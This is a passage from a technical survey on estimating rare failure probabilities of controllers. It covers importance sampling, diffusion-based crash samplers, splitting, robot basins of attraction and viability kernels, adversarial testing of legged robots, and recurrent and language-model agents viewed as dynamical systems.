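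Let h(s) be the probability that a run now in state s will end in failure under ordinary disturbances. If disturbance x takes the machine from s to s′, the ideal proposal draws x with density

q*(x | s) = ρ(x | s) · h(s′)/h(s)

A gust that triples the probability of failure is drawn three times as often as normal. A step from state s to state s′ has the weight h(s)/h(s′), where h is the probability of failure from a given state. When we multiply these weights along a run, the intermediate terms cancel, leaving h at the start divided by h at the end. Every run under this proposal ends in failure, where h is 1, so every run has the weight h(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. This is the probability we want to estimate, so a single run would give the exact answer.

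But to build this proposal, the tester must already know h everywhere, including at s₀. Learning h is a reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The expected return from s is h(s), which at every step before the end equals the average of h(s′) over the possible disturbances. A learning algorithm that almost never encounters a failure has almost no reward to learn from. An imperfect estimate of h can still produce a useful proposal, because the weights correct for its errors.

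### Learned proposals from 2021 to 2024

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) introduces Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which learns h and the proposal together as the simulation runs. They tested it on a car turning left across the path of another car, with a common and a rare version of the crash, and on LunarLander with a hand-written controller. One baseline was the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly draws runs, keeps those closest to failure and refits the proposal to them.

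The table shows each method's average error and its spread over five repetitions, both as percentages of the true failure rate.

| Task | True failure rate | APE | Cross-entropy | Direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, common crash | 6.3% | −1 ± 99 | −100 ± 0 | 4 ± 104 |
| Left turn, rare crash | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 64 ± 169 | −100 ± 0 | −100 ± 0 |
| LunarLander | 0.13% | −2 ± 98 | −90 ± 5 | 6 ± 32 |

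For the rare crash, APE's estimate stabilized after about 1,000 episodes, and its proposal caused a crash in 75% of episodes. Direct sampling would need about 1.8 million episodes for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. But APE's estimates had a spread larger than the failure rate, so a single estimate gives little more than the order of magnitude. On LunarLander, direct sampling was more consistent than APE.

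*A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) tests learned proposals on a pendulum balanced by a hand-written controller, with random torques over 20 steps. The pendulum falls about twice in 100,000 runs, so direct sampling would see about one fall on average in the 50,000 runs allowed for each estimate. The paper's best algorithm, PG-AIS, adjusts the proposal by policy gradient, a standard reinforcement learning technique. With a single proposal, its average error was 51%, about the same as the cross-entropy method's 52%. With two proposals, the error was 10% for PG-AIS and 25% for the cross-entropy method, compared with 103% for direct sampling. These errors are measured against a rate estimated from five million direct runs, which would contain about 98 falls, so that rate is itself uncertain by about 10%.

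PG-AIS did much worse on larger systems. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) retested it with one proposal against their own method, SPAIS, in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*. SPAIS keeps a collection of trajectories and draws possible replacements from the current proposal. It tends to accept those that are more probable under natural disturbances, or closer to failure, than the proposal's density suggests. It then trains the proposal on the updated collection. Each estimate again used 50,000 runs, and the table gives the average error and spread over ten trials as percentages of the true rate.

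| System | Random disturbances per run | Direct sampling | Cross-entropy | PG-AIS | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39 ± 99 | −54 ± 5 | −41 ± 28 | −4 ± 6 |
| Car at a crosswalk | 500 | 15 ± 36 | −22 ± 11 | −26 ± 55 | −2 ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | 30 ± 55 | −18 ± 50 | −91 ± 10 | −5 ± 27 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 1,200 | 39 ± 88 | 63 ± 175 | −91 ± 45 | 6 ± 10 |

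The F-16 controller has to roll the wings level before it pulls up. The proposal that SPAIS learned increases the error in the measured roll angle just before the pull-up, which delays the pull-up enough to cause a ground collision.

The true failure rates in these four systems lie between 2 and 7 in 100,000, so SPAIS has not yet been shown to measure a probability as low as 1 in a million. Most of the controllers follow hand-written rules, but this matters less because the method needs only a simulator and treats the controller as a black box.

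### Diffusion models and 771 million simulated crossings

More recent work uses diffusion models, neural networks that learn to turn random noise into realistic samples by removing the noise in small steps. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models to generate sensor errors that make a simulated car crash at a four-way intersection. The car measures the position and speed of one other vehicle 23 times per run, with random errors in each measurement.

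To check the results, they first ran about 771 million direct simulations, which took three weeks on a computer cluster and produced 5,020 crashes. The crash rate depended heavily on where the other vehicle came from:

| Other vehicle's origin | Direct runs | Crashes | Crash rate | Crash rate with diffusion samples | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 × 10⁻⁶ | 21% | 0.80 |
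| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 2.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.9% | 0.43 |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 9.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.6% | 0.78 |
| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 7.57 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.5% | 0.90 |

Training took between 16 and 90 hours on one graphics card. In each round the model generated errors, the simulator measured how close the vehicles came, and the model trained on the tenth of the samples that brought them closest. The target distance fell until the runs ended in crashes. For vehicles from the south, about one generated sample in five caused a crash, while the cross-entropy method found no crashes.

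Coverage measures how much of the variety among the real crashes the generated crashes capture, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model scored 0.43 for vehicles from the west, so it missed a large part of that variety. The tester would not have known this without the direct runs.

These simulated crash rates don't apply to real cars, because Wang and colleagues chose the amount of sensor noise to make crashes reasonably frequent. The models don't estimate probabilities, so the crash rates in the table come from direct sampling. To use the generated crashes for importance sampling, the tester would also need the density with which the model produces each one.

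*Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) first tried training one model on all four directions. Crashes with vehicles from the north soon dominated the training data, and the model failed to capture the others, so the final version uses a separate model for each direction. At the rates above, if the four directions were equally common, about 87% of crashes would involve vehicles from the north and 0.2% vehicles from the south. Missing the southern crashes would hardly change the overall estimate, but it would hide them from an engineer trying to fix every fault.

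The subject now has its own textbook. Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, in *Algorithms for Validation*, cover failure search and probability estimation alongside formal methods.

### Splitting a rare failure into common steps

Splitting doesn't need a proposal. The tester chooses a score function, which gives each run a number for how close it came to failure, and sets a series of levels that lead up to failure. The failure probability is then a product:

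p = P(level 1) × P(level 2, given level 1) × P(level 3, given level 2) × …

A probability of 10⁻⁶ can be split into six levels, each with a probability of 0.1. With 1,000 independent samples at each level, the squared relative error per level is (1 − 0.1)/(1,000 × 0.1) = 0.009. The six squared errors add up to 0.054, so the relative error of the product is √0.054, or about 23%. The estimate takes about 6,000 runs, while direct sampling would need about 2 × 10⁷ for the same accuracy.

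When the loop is noisy, the simulator can save the state of each run that reaches a new level and continue several copies from that state with fresh noise. Without noise, the copies would all follow the same path and add no information. A failure basin is defined for the noise-free loop, so a search for one has to split over starting states instead.

In subset simulation, the tester runs 1,000 random starts and keeps the 100 with the highest scores. The lowest of these 100 scores becomes the first level. From each remaining start, the tester takes small random steps through the state space that preserve the reference distribution, rejecting any step to a start that scores below the level. When there are 1,000 starts again, the tester keeps the 100 highest-scoring ones and repeats the procedure until at least a tenth of the starts fail.

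The walk is like the one that measures a basin's volume from the inside, but it begins outside the failure basin and doesn't need a known failure. Nearby starts on the same walk tend to have similar scores, so the samples aren't independent and the real error is larger than 23%.

### When the score doesn't rise towards failure

Splitting works only if the score rises as starts get closer to the failure basin. Suppose the tester scores each pendulum run by its final distance from the goal. Every start that settles at the goal then gets the same score, however close it is to the failure basin. The choice of the best 100 is therefore arbitrary, and the walks wander over all the successful starts. Six rounds of 1,000 runs then have about a 0.6% chance of hitting a basin with a probability of 10⁻⁶, the same as 6,000 random starts.

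The accumulated penalty varies between successful starts, but the variation doesn't show how close a start is to the failure basin. A pendulum that starts at the bottom collects more penalty than one that starts near the top, wherever the basin lies. A score like this can lead the search away from failure.

Importance sampling has the same weakness when a score guides the proposal. In Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)*, the proposal multiplies the density of each scenario by e^(βS), where S is its score and β sets how strongly the score counts. They prove that this makes failures more common only if the average of e^(βS) is higher among failures than among successes. In the best case, every failure outscores every success by at least some margin m, and the share of failures among the samples is then at least

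1 / (1 + e^(−βm)(1 − p)/p)

For p = 10⁻⁶, half the samples fail when βm is about 14. If failures and successes have the same scores, β has no effect on the fraction of samples that fail.

For crashes and falls, there is often a natural score, such as the smallest distance between two vehicles or the lowest height of a robot's head. Wrong attractors are harder, because a trajectory that settles at the goal may never come near them. One partial remedy is to use the time a run takes to settle. A trajectory that starts at a small distance d from a basin boundary often lingers near an unstable state on the boundary, such as an edge state, while that distance grows like de^(λt). Leaving takes about

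(1/λ) ln(1/d)

plus a constant, so a late arrival may mean that the start was close to the boundary.

In the scalar loop, run length is a weak signal of how close a start is to failure, because halving the distance to the boundary at 1 adds only about one step. A start at 0.9 takes 6 steps to come within 0.1 of the goal, a start at 0.99 takes 10 and a start at 0.999 takes 13. A start a millionth inside the boundary is 100,000 times closer to it than the start at 0.9, but takes about 23 steps, less than four times as many.

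That delay is enough for subset simulation in the scalar loop, because nothing else delays a run as much. In a larger system, many runs settle late for unrelated reasons. A pendulum that needs one more swing to reach the top could easily take longer than one that started close to a failure basin. The delay also goes unmeasured if the episode ends before the run settles, or if the tester records only whether the run succeeded.

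### Learning from weaker versions of the controller

Uesato and colleagues used the agent's training to learn where to look for failures, rather than using subset simulation or the cross-entropy method, because their failure signal was only a yes or no. Earlier versions of an agent fail much more often than the final one, and training has already simulated those failures.

They recorded each training episode's starting condition, the stage of training and whether the agent failed. They then trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for failures in the finished agent, they drew a batch of random starting conditions, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted probability of failure, and repeated this with new batches until the agent failed.

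They tested the method on the humanoid agents and on agents that drove a simulated car around randomly generated tracks, where hitting a wall counted as failure. The table gives the median effort, over five agents, needed to find one failure, and the effort needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% confidence.

| Task | Find a failure: random | Find a failure: predictor | Estimate the rate: random | Estimate the rate: predictor |
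|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 episodes | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The predictor reduced the testing needed to find a humanoid failure by a factor of about 3,100, but reduced the testing needed to estimate the failure rate by a factor of only 34. The gain was smaller for the estimate because it must account for all the bad starts, while a search needs to find only one. The estimation method sampled starts in proportion to the square root of their predicted risk and then reweighted the results. The square root is the best choice when the predictions are accurate and the tester controls the start but not the noise.

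The predictor needs to rank starts by how likely they are to cause a failure, but it doesn't need to get the overall failure rate right. If the final agent fails from the same starts as an earlier version, only a thousand times less often, the ranking is still correct. The method assumes that the agent keeps failing from roughly the same starts as it improves. Repeating the starts that caused failures during training is less reliable than using the predictor. One humanoid agent no longer failed from any of those starts but still failed from others.

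In an independent test, *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) trained controllers to brake a car before it hit an obstacle. When only the initial speed varied, random testing needed an average of 10,738 episodes to find a crash, and the predictor needed 6. When a patch of road with varying friction was added, the averages were 22,252 and 36.

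They also found that the predictor's performance varied widely with the training process. A policy doesn't improve steadily during training, so old failures can predict new ones poorly. Smaller training updates helped only a little. They then fitted a mixture of bell curves to the recorded failures and sampled new starts from it. Finding a failure this way took an average of 4 episodes in the harder task but 3,991 in the simpler one. Alternating between the mixture and the predictor, and refitting the mixture as new failures appeared, reduced the average to 3 episodes in the simpler task, while the harder one took 5.

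A failure basin that appears late in training is the worst case for this approach, because earlier versions of the controller never failed there. The predictor would assign a low risk to starting states that lead to the basin, so the search would avoid them. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the predictor, which at most doubles the amount of testing. This protects against a predictor worse than random testing, but it will still miss a new basin that is too small for random tests to hit.

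### How a small error bar can hide a missed failure

An importance sampling estimate can be badly wrong and still look precise. Suppose a controller fails in two ways, each with a probability of 10⁻⁵. The learned proposal often draws the first failure, but draws the second only once in 100 million runs. A sample of 50,000 runs then has a 0.05% chance of including the second failure. The estimate will almost certainly be close to 10⁻⁵, half the true value.

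The tester calculates the standard error from the weights in the sample, so a failure that never appears there has no effect on it. The reported error could be as little as 2%. The actual standard error is about 4.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 22 times the failure probability, because the neglected failure would have a weight of 1,000 if it appeared. The estimate is still correct on average over all possible samples, but only because about one sample in 2,000 greatly overestimates the failure probability.

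This happened with the balanced pendulum, which can fall to the left or the right. When Corso and colleagues used a single proposal, it tended to find falls in only one direction. The estimates were 51% too low on average, with a spread of only 2 percentage points across ten trials. Repeating the estimate didn't expose the error, because a proposal that finds only left falls gives the same answer as one that finds only right falls. In the left-turn task of Xu and colleagues, the cross-entropy method estimated a crash rate of almost zero every time. The true rate was 6.3%, so 100 direct runs would have produced about six crashes.

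Using several proposals can help. With two, each specialised in one direction of fall, the average error of the pendulum estimates shrank from −51% to −4%. But a tester can't tell how many proposals are enough without knowing how many ways the controller can fail, which is obvious for a pendulum but may not be for other systems.

Including the reference distribution in the mixture limits the weights but doesn't guarantee the missing failure will appear. In the example with two failures, drawing half of the 50,000 runs directly would raise the chance of seeing the missing failure to only 22%. Corso and colleagues found that such a mixture didn't improve their estimates, possibly because the direct runs never produced a failure. The upper bound of Dietrich and colleagues allows for failures that the sample missed. After 50,000 runs with a weight limit of 2, this bound can't fall below 3.4 ×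 10⁻⁴, which is 17 times the true failure probability.

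## Falls and other failure regions in robots

A walking robot's motion changes abruptly whenever a foot lands. Researchers often study its closed-loop dynamics by recording the state once per step, just after a landing, and working out how each recorded state leads to the next. For a simple enough walker, they can use this method to map the gait's whole basin of attraction.

### A thin basin for the simplest walker

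The simplest walking model has two rigid legs joined by a hinge at the hip, where nearly all its mass is. It has no motor, and gravity carries it down a slope. In *How to Keep From Falling Forward*, Wisse, Schwab and colleagues (2005) study it on a slope of 0.004 radians, about a quarter of a degree.

Both feet touch the ground at the moment of landing, so the angle of one leg fixes the angle of the other. The speed of the rear leg just after the impact also follows from the motion of the front leg. Two numbers therefore describe the start of a step: the angle θ of the front leg, which now carries the walker, and its angular velocity θ̇. The simulation swings the legs until the next landing, applies the impact and swaps the roles of the legs. This gives the step-to-step map

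(θ, θ̇) at step n + 1 = S((θ, θ̇) at step n)

A regular gait is a fixed point of S. The walker has a stable one at θ = 0.1534 and θ̇ = −0.1561, in units where the leg length and gravity are both 1.

In 2001 Schwab and Wisse computed the basin of this gait by cell mapping. The method divides the possible starts into small cells, applies S to the centre of each cell and records which cell contains the result. A few extra cells represent falls. Each cell has one successor, as in Dash's grid policies, and following the successors from cell to cell shows where every start ends up.

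The basin is a very thin strip, covering only 0.3% of the starts from which some motion of the swinging leg could keep the walker going. From most other starts, the walker falls forwards or backwards.

Energy explains part of this. The hip needs a speed of at least 2 sin((θ − 0.004)/2) to pass over the front foot, which is 0.149 at the gait's leg angle. The gait starts each step at 0.156, so a disturbance that slows the hip by 5% makes the walker fall backwards. The swinging leg can't prevent the fall because it is too light to affect the hip before the next landing.

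Falling forwards is easier to prevent. Wisse and colleagues added a damped spring at the hip that pulls the swinging leg to a fixed angle in front of the other leg. The gait stayed almost the same, but its basin grew as the spring was made stiffer, and with a stiff enough spring the basin can fill nearly all of the achievable region.

The idea was tested on Mike, a 7-kilogram robot with pneumatic muscles. Mapping Mike's basin would have taken too many experiments, so Mike instead walked off steps of increasing height. Higher muscle pressure, which stiffens the hip, let it walk off higher steps without falling. The comparison with the model is only qualitative, since Mike has knees, round feet and heavier legs.

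### The viability kernel

The basin of attraction of one gait may be the wrong thing to measure when a robot can choose its actions. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, point out that a robot outside the basin can still avoid failure by taking a different action. They instead use the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one sequence of actions avoids failure forever.

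The scalar loop shows the difference between avoidable and unavoidable failures. Its environment is x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.5(x(t)³ + u(t)). The controller u = −x succeeds only from starts between −1 and 1. Suppose the motor can supply any u from −8 to 8, and failure means that x grows without limit. From x = 1.5 the controller fails, but u = −3.375 would cancel the cubic term and hold the state still. The motor can cancel this term up to x = 2, where it reaches 8. Beyond that, even full power can't stop x from growing.

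The viability kernel therefore runs from −2 to 2, twice the width of the basin. A better controller could recover from starts between 1 and 2, but recovering from starts beyond 2 would require a stronger motor.

Heim and Spröwitz computed the kernel for a model of running, a body bouncing on a springy leg. The model's total energy is constant, so a single number, the normalised height at the top of each hop, describes the state. The action is the angle at which the leg lands. The model fails if the body hits the ground or reverses direction.

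One study simulated every combination of 800 heights and 800 landing angles and deleted the combinations that failed at once. It then deleted every combination that led to a height with no safe angle left, and repeated this until nothing changed. The heights that still had a safe angle formed the viability kernel. With a fixed landing angle, hopping is stable only for a narrow range of angles, but much of the space outside the basins of attraction for stable hopping is viable if the angle can change from hop to hop.

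Two robots with the same kernel can need different levels of precision from their controllers. Heim and Spröwitz found the same kernel for a straight springy leg and a jointed one, but the jointed leg had 36% more viable combinations of height and angle. No controller can guarantee survival if its landing angle may be off by more than 10.75 degrees with the straight leg, or 20 degrees with the jointed one.

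Finding a kernel on a grid takes even more computation than mapping a basin, because the grid must cover actions as well as states. Heim and Spröwitz note that faster approximations exist for some classes of system, but these generally work only up to 6 to 10 dimensions.

Comparing two controllers on the same machine takes less work but gives a rougher estimate of which failures a better controller could avoid. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a hand-designed fallback controller for a four-rotor drone recovered from 60% of the tested states, and a learned one from 84%. At least 24% of the states were therefore recoverable even though the hand-designed controller failed from them. The 16% from which the learned controller failed may be unrecoverable, or a better controller might recover from them.

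A controller that plans ahead can also be constrained to keep its planned states viable. *Koopman DCM* (2026) reports simulated balancing tests of this constraint on the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. The robot fell in 45 of 90 trials without the constraint and in none with it. On a two-legged robot with wheels, the constraint reduced falls from 30 to 15 in 90 trials. The constraint applies to a simplified model of the robot, so it can't rule out every fall.

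### Where a humanoid can still recover

A humanoid with 29 joints has too many states to cover with a grid, so recent studies take one fixed controller and train a neural network to predict which states the controller can recover from.

In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained an emergency-stop policy to bring a simulated G1 humanoid to a standing halt. They then started the robot from random moments in recordings of human movement. The robot stopped without falling in 96.4% of 179,650 episodes.

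This is close to a basin stability estimate for a trained controller, with the recordings as the reference distribution. The standard error is about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimate depends heavily on which movements the recordings contain. Success stayed above 94% for starting speeds below 2 metres per second and declined at higher speeds, so recordings with more running would give a lower estimate.

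Long and colleagues also trained two networks to estimate whether a stop would succeed. One predicts the probability of success, and the other gives a danger score based on the robot's height, tilt and speed. The researchers replayed 59 motion clips in a second simulator, found the moment of highest danger in each, and triggered a stop near that moment ten times per clip.

| Highest danger score in the clip | Failed stops |
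|---|---|
| 0.6 or lower | 9 of 510 |
| 0.85 or higher | 45 of 50 |
| Above 1.0 (also counted in the row above) | 30 of 30 |

The danger score therefore ranks states by how likely the stop policy is to fail from them, which is what splitting requires of a score function. A network trained in simulation computes the score, so the score may be wrong in states unlike those in the training data.

In use, the robot attempts a stop only if both networks approve, and otherwise it lets itself fall with its joints damped. Long and colleagues report that 99.78% of approvals were correct and that the rule wrongly approved 3.89% of the stops that were going to fail. If both figures describe the same 179,650 episodes, the rule rejected about a third of the stops that would have worked, so the robot would often fall when it could have stayed standing.

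If a tester chooses training states by setting the joint angles at random, a foot may end up inside the floor, and the simulator then produces wildly unrealistic motion. A uniform sample over a box in state space, the usual starting point for basin stability, would consist largely of such states. Feng, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring*, therefore use only states that the simulated robot can reach by moving.

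The method predicts whether a balancing policy for the G1 will recover from a given state, meaning that the robot returns to a steady stance within three seconds. Data from ordinary runs are used to train one network to predict recovery and another to estimate how uncertain that prediction is. A second policy, the explorer, is then trained to steer the robot towards uncertain states while avoiding those from which it clearly cannot recover. The balancing policy takes over from the states the explorer finds, the outcomes are added to the training data, and the cycle repeats until the explorer finds too few new states. The finished monitor treats any state that is still uncertain as unrecoverable.

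Feng and colleagues average over random sensor noise, friction and body mass rather than assume the worst case, because several worst-case disturbances at once could easily overpower the robot and leave an impractically small set of recoverable states. The monitor also worked on a physical G1 without further training. But the explorer searches for unfamiliar states, so it could miss a small failure region surrounded by states that the networks already rate as familiar and safe.

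### Attacking a four-legged robot

An adversary searches for failures directly, including in familiar states. Shi and colleagues trained a neural network as an adversary to topple walking robots. It receives the same information as the walking controller and chooses a new disturbance at every control step.

The adversary loses a point for each step the robot survives. It also earns partial credit when the robot tilts, shakes or overloads its motors, so it can start learning before it has caused a fall. Without the credit for tilting and shaking, it still learned to topple the robot, but training took 650 rounds instead of 240.

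Early versions of the attack switched back and forth between the largest allowed disturbances. Real errors in a robot's estimate of its own tilt change more smoothly, so Shi and colleagues added a training penalty for abrupt changes. Against the stronger controller, from the DARPA contest, they also limited each disturbance to changing by at most a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds.

The adversary could attack that controller with velocity commands of up to 0.5 metres per second, tilt errors of up to 3 degrees and forces of up to 15 newtons on the feet. No single kind of attack caused a fall within these limits, but any two together did, so testing commands, sensors and pushes separately would have missed these falls. On simulated stairs, the adversary first turned the robot towards the edge of a step and then made it fall.

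Shi and colleagues retrained the controller, replacing the usual random disturbances with the adversary in 5% of the training runs. The new controller's resistance to further attacks carried over to the real robot. Retraining changed the average error in its walking speed by less than 0.01 metres per second on every terrain tested.

Controllers that aren't learned can have such weaknesses too. The same method toppled a simulated Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot whose controller plans its movements with explicit equations.

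Each training run tends to settle on one way of causing a fall, and Shi and colleagues' method is not guaranteed to find them all. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) addresses this with an evolutionary search that collects terrains on which the robot fails in different ways. In simulations of two-legged and four-legged robots, these terrains also helped improve learned controllers.

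### Building basins into a robot's network

A designer could also try to build good basins into a controller from the start. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Ghost Attractor Networks* with a decoder, the part of a robot's neural network that turns a summary of camera images and instructions into movements. Before each decision, the decoder's internal state, a list of 64 numbers, moves a few steps towards a valley in a learned energy surface. The network then computes the robot's next movements from the resulting state. Different valleys are meant to correspond to different behaviours.

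They tested the decoder on ten simulated tabletop tasks, with 20 trials of each, and then tried to strengthen its attractors. Contraction here measures how strongly the internal state is drawn in at each step. The error column shows how far the decoder's output is from recorded demonstrations.

| Version of the decoder | Contraction per step | Error on recordings | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
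| Original | 40% | 0.0094 | 81.5% |
| Extra pull towards attractors | 85% | 0.0087 | 65.5% |
| Basins pushed farther apart | about 40% | 0.0094 | 74.5% |
| Attractors in only 16 of the 64 dimensions | 97% | 0.0073 | 77.5% |
| Energy surface with a fixed shape | 33% | 0.0073 | 72.5% |

The extra pull more than doubled the contraction and lowered success by 16 percentage points. Chance variation among trials is very unlikely to explain the 32 additional failures in 200 trials, but it could easily explain the 4-point drop for the version with the strongest contraction.

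Contraction makes different internal states more alike, which helps if the differences are errors but does harm if they carry information about what the robot should do. Wang and colleagues found that the extra contraction mixed up states from different tasks, because the same phase of movement, such as reaching for an object, occurs in many of them. The 16-dimensional version left the other 48 dimensions free, which may be why it lost so little despite contracting more.

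These valleys belong to the decoder's internal state, not to the closed loop, and the decoder can settle quickly and reliably on a movement that knocks over the cup. Even in the full loop, convergence is only useful if it leads to the desired state. A pendulum without a motor, for example, converges to hanging down.

Error on the recordings predicted task success no better, since every altered version had equal or lower error than the original but did worse at the tasks. In a simpler decoder without attractors, adding a signal for the current phase of the task lowered the error from 0.011 to 0.008 but cut success from 68% to 24.5%. Recordings contain only the states visited in the demonstrations, and a robot acting on its own can drift into others.

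### From simulator to machine

Wang and colleagues tested task success only in simulation, which can miss failure regions that the real robot has. A simulator can also introduce failure regions that the robot doesn't have, perhaps because of how it handles contact or, as with the pendulum controllers, because of its time step. *ROBOGATE* (2026) reports that one trained robot policy was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another.

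The easiest check on a simulated failure is to repeat the test in a second simulator. *Booster Lab* (2026) describes a training process for humanoids that runs each finished policy in MuJoCo, a simulator with its own physics engine, and then in Webots, another simulator, before trying it on a robot. Failures at any stage can lead to changes in the training data or the simulation. A failure is suspect if it appears in only one simulator and more credible if it appears in both, though both may model the robot incorrectly in the same way, for example by using the wrong motor strength.

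Hardware gives a stronger check, especially if the tester predicts a threshold in advance. When Shi and colleagues scaled their attack on the stronger controller up and down, both the simulated and the real robot withstood tilt errors of 2 degrees and failed at 3. The agreement at 2 degrees matters as much as the failure at 3, because a simulator that exaggerated the danger would have predicted a fall at 2 degrees too. They left out the foot forces because they couldn't reproduce them accurately on the real robot. An automatic stop also ended the hardware run before the robot hit the ground.

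Long and colleagues chose five clips for a similar comparison on a physical G1, with danger scores from −0.56 to 1.10. This range lets the comparison test predicted successes as well as predicted failures.

Failures missing from the simulator have to be found through experiments on the real robot. *SafeFall* identified six causes of falls in hardware experiments and reproduced them in simulation. Real falls usually had several causes at once, such as sensor drift together with a push, or a foot slipping during a control delay, so each simulated run combined one to three causes, chosen according to how often they had occurred together on the robot. The simulation would still lack any cause that never arose in the experiments.

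Some differences between policies show up only in hardware tests. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) warns that policies which complete the same task can differ greatly in how they touch the terrain. Its hardware tests on ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot, counted contacts between the lower leg and the steps, which can reveal a problem before any fall. For each training method, three trained policies made 100 crossings each. Even if none of those 300 crossings had ended in a fall, the 95% upper bound on the average fall rate would be about 1%.

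## Controllers with memory and language-model agents

A controller with memory can act differently in the same physical situation, depending on what happened earlier. Some tasks require this, such as navigating a maze when the agent sees only a small part of it and has to remember where it has been. To predict the next step of the closed loop, we need both the physical state s and the memory h. The full state is therefore the pair (s, h), and each basin is a set of such pairs.

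### One position in two basins

A one-bit memory, m, can serve as a crude safety switch in the scalar loop's controller. While m is 0, the controller applies u = −x as before. If |x| ever exceeds 0.8, the controller sets m to 1 and keeps the motor off from then on.

From x = 0.5 with m = 0, the state goes 0.5, 0.31, 0.17, 0.09 and on towards the goal. From the same position with m = 1, it goes 0.5, 0.56, 0.65, 0.79, 1.04, 1.59 and diverges. A tester who clears the memory before each run would find that every start within 0.8 of the goal succeeds. In use, a gust might push x to 0.85 and set m to 1. If an operator then puts the machine back at 0.5 without clearing its memory, it will fail.

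The reference distribution therefore has to cover memory as well. A learned memory is often a list of hundreds of numbers, and the controller may never reach values chosen at random, just as random joint angles can put a robot's foot through the floor. Sampling from memories recorded during ordinary runs is safer.

### Trained agents that settle into cycles

A recurrent policy is a neural network that updates a list of numbers, its memory, after each observation. In *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied where the joint state of memory and environment ends up. Their agents either moved through random mazes on a 10×10 grid, seeing only the 3×3 cells around them, or played Procgen's arcade-style games, which have randomly generated levels. The researchers used two training methods and three kinds of memory: a simple recurrent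 network, a gated one (GRU) and a newer design called Mamba.

Each trial kept the agent in the same maze or level for several episodes. Reaching the goal sent the agent back to the start but left its memory intact. In the mazes, an agent typically explored for about 250 steps before settling on a route. It then repeated that route, and its memory followed a closed loop, returning to within about 10⁻⁵ of its earlier value on each lap.

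Li and colleagues added random noise to the memory partway through a cycle to test whether these cycles attract nearby states. In the mazes and most of the games, the memory soon returned to the same cycle. In two games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it wandered for much longer and returned only partially, and only in some levels. Enemies, projectiles or fish keep moving in these games, so the agent rarely sees the same sequence twice. Over 1,000 steps, small differences between paired runs shrank in trained networks and grew in random ones.

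This is good evidence of local attraction, but the perturbation results are plotted trajectories, without a count of how many returned. The noise tests also left the observations unchanged. If the observations were replayed from the undisturbed run, the tests show that the effect of noise on the memory fades when the input stays the same, which is easier than recovering in a live environment.

Another test shows that the memory can have several basins under identical input. Li and colleagues recorded the observations from one lap of a successful route and played them on repeat to a network, starting from 100,000 random memory states. The runs ended in many different cycles, whereas a single basin would have led them all to the same one. In most of these cycles, the network chose actions that didn't match the recorded route. Those actions would take the agent somewhere else in a live maze,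 but the test doesn't show where. Running the network in a live maze from the same memory states and counting how many lead to the goal would estimate basin stability over memory.

### The same test on a failing agent

Most of the cycles that Li and colleagues describe are successful behaviour, because they analysed fully trained agents that had settled on a working route. According to their pseudocode, maze training also cleared the memory whenever an episode timed out, so an agent never carried memory from a failed episode into the next one.

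A tester could apply the same noise to a stuck agent, such as one that keeps walking back and forth in a dead end. If the agent returns to the same path after most disturbances, the path is probably a failure attractor. If small disturbances free it, the path is at most weakly attracting and may just be a long transient. The tester could then leave the agent where it is and replace its memory with a blank memory or one from a successful run. If the agent now reaches the goal, the failure depended on its memory and not on its position alone.

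Li and colleagues did a version of this swap with working agents. When they gave an agent at the start of a maze the memory from a settled run, it typically settled after about 50 steps instead of 250. The memory changed the agent's behavior from the same position, although the agent succeeded with either memory.

### When the state is text

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A language-model agent uses the text to choose actions, such as running a command, and adds each result to the text. The agent's memory is the text so far, called the context, so the full state is the context plus the outside world.

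If every step adds to the context, the full state never repeats. The loop then has no equilibria or cycles in the strict sense, even if the agent issues the same command forever. Researchers instead look for repetition in part of the state, such as the latest action or the topic of conversation. This repetition can stop at any time, because the rest of the context keeps changing.

A loop that keeps only a limited amount of text avoids this problem. If it always picks the most likely token and the outside world has finitely many states, it must eventually repeat itself, as Dash's grid policies do. This could take an astronomical number of steps, however. Most agents choose tokens partly at random, so the starting text determines only the probability of each outcome.

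### Paraphrases that alternate

The clearest example of cycling text comes from a loop whose context doesn't grow. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to paraphrase a text repeatedly for 15 rounds, each time giving them only the latest version. They used 1,000 English sentences and eight models, along with some longer and some Chinese texts.

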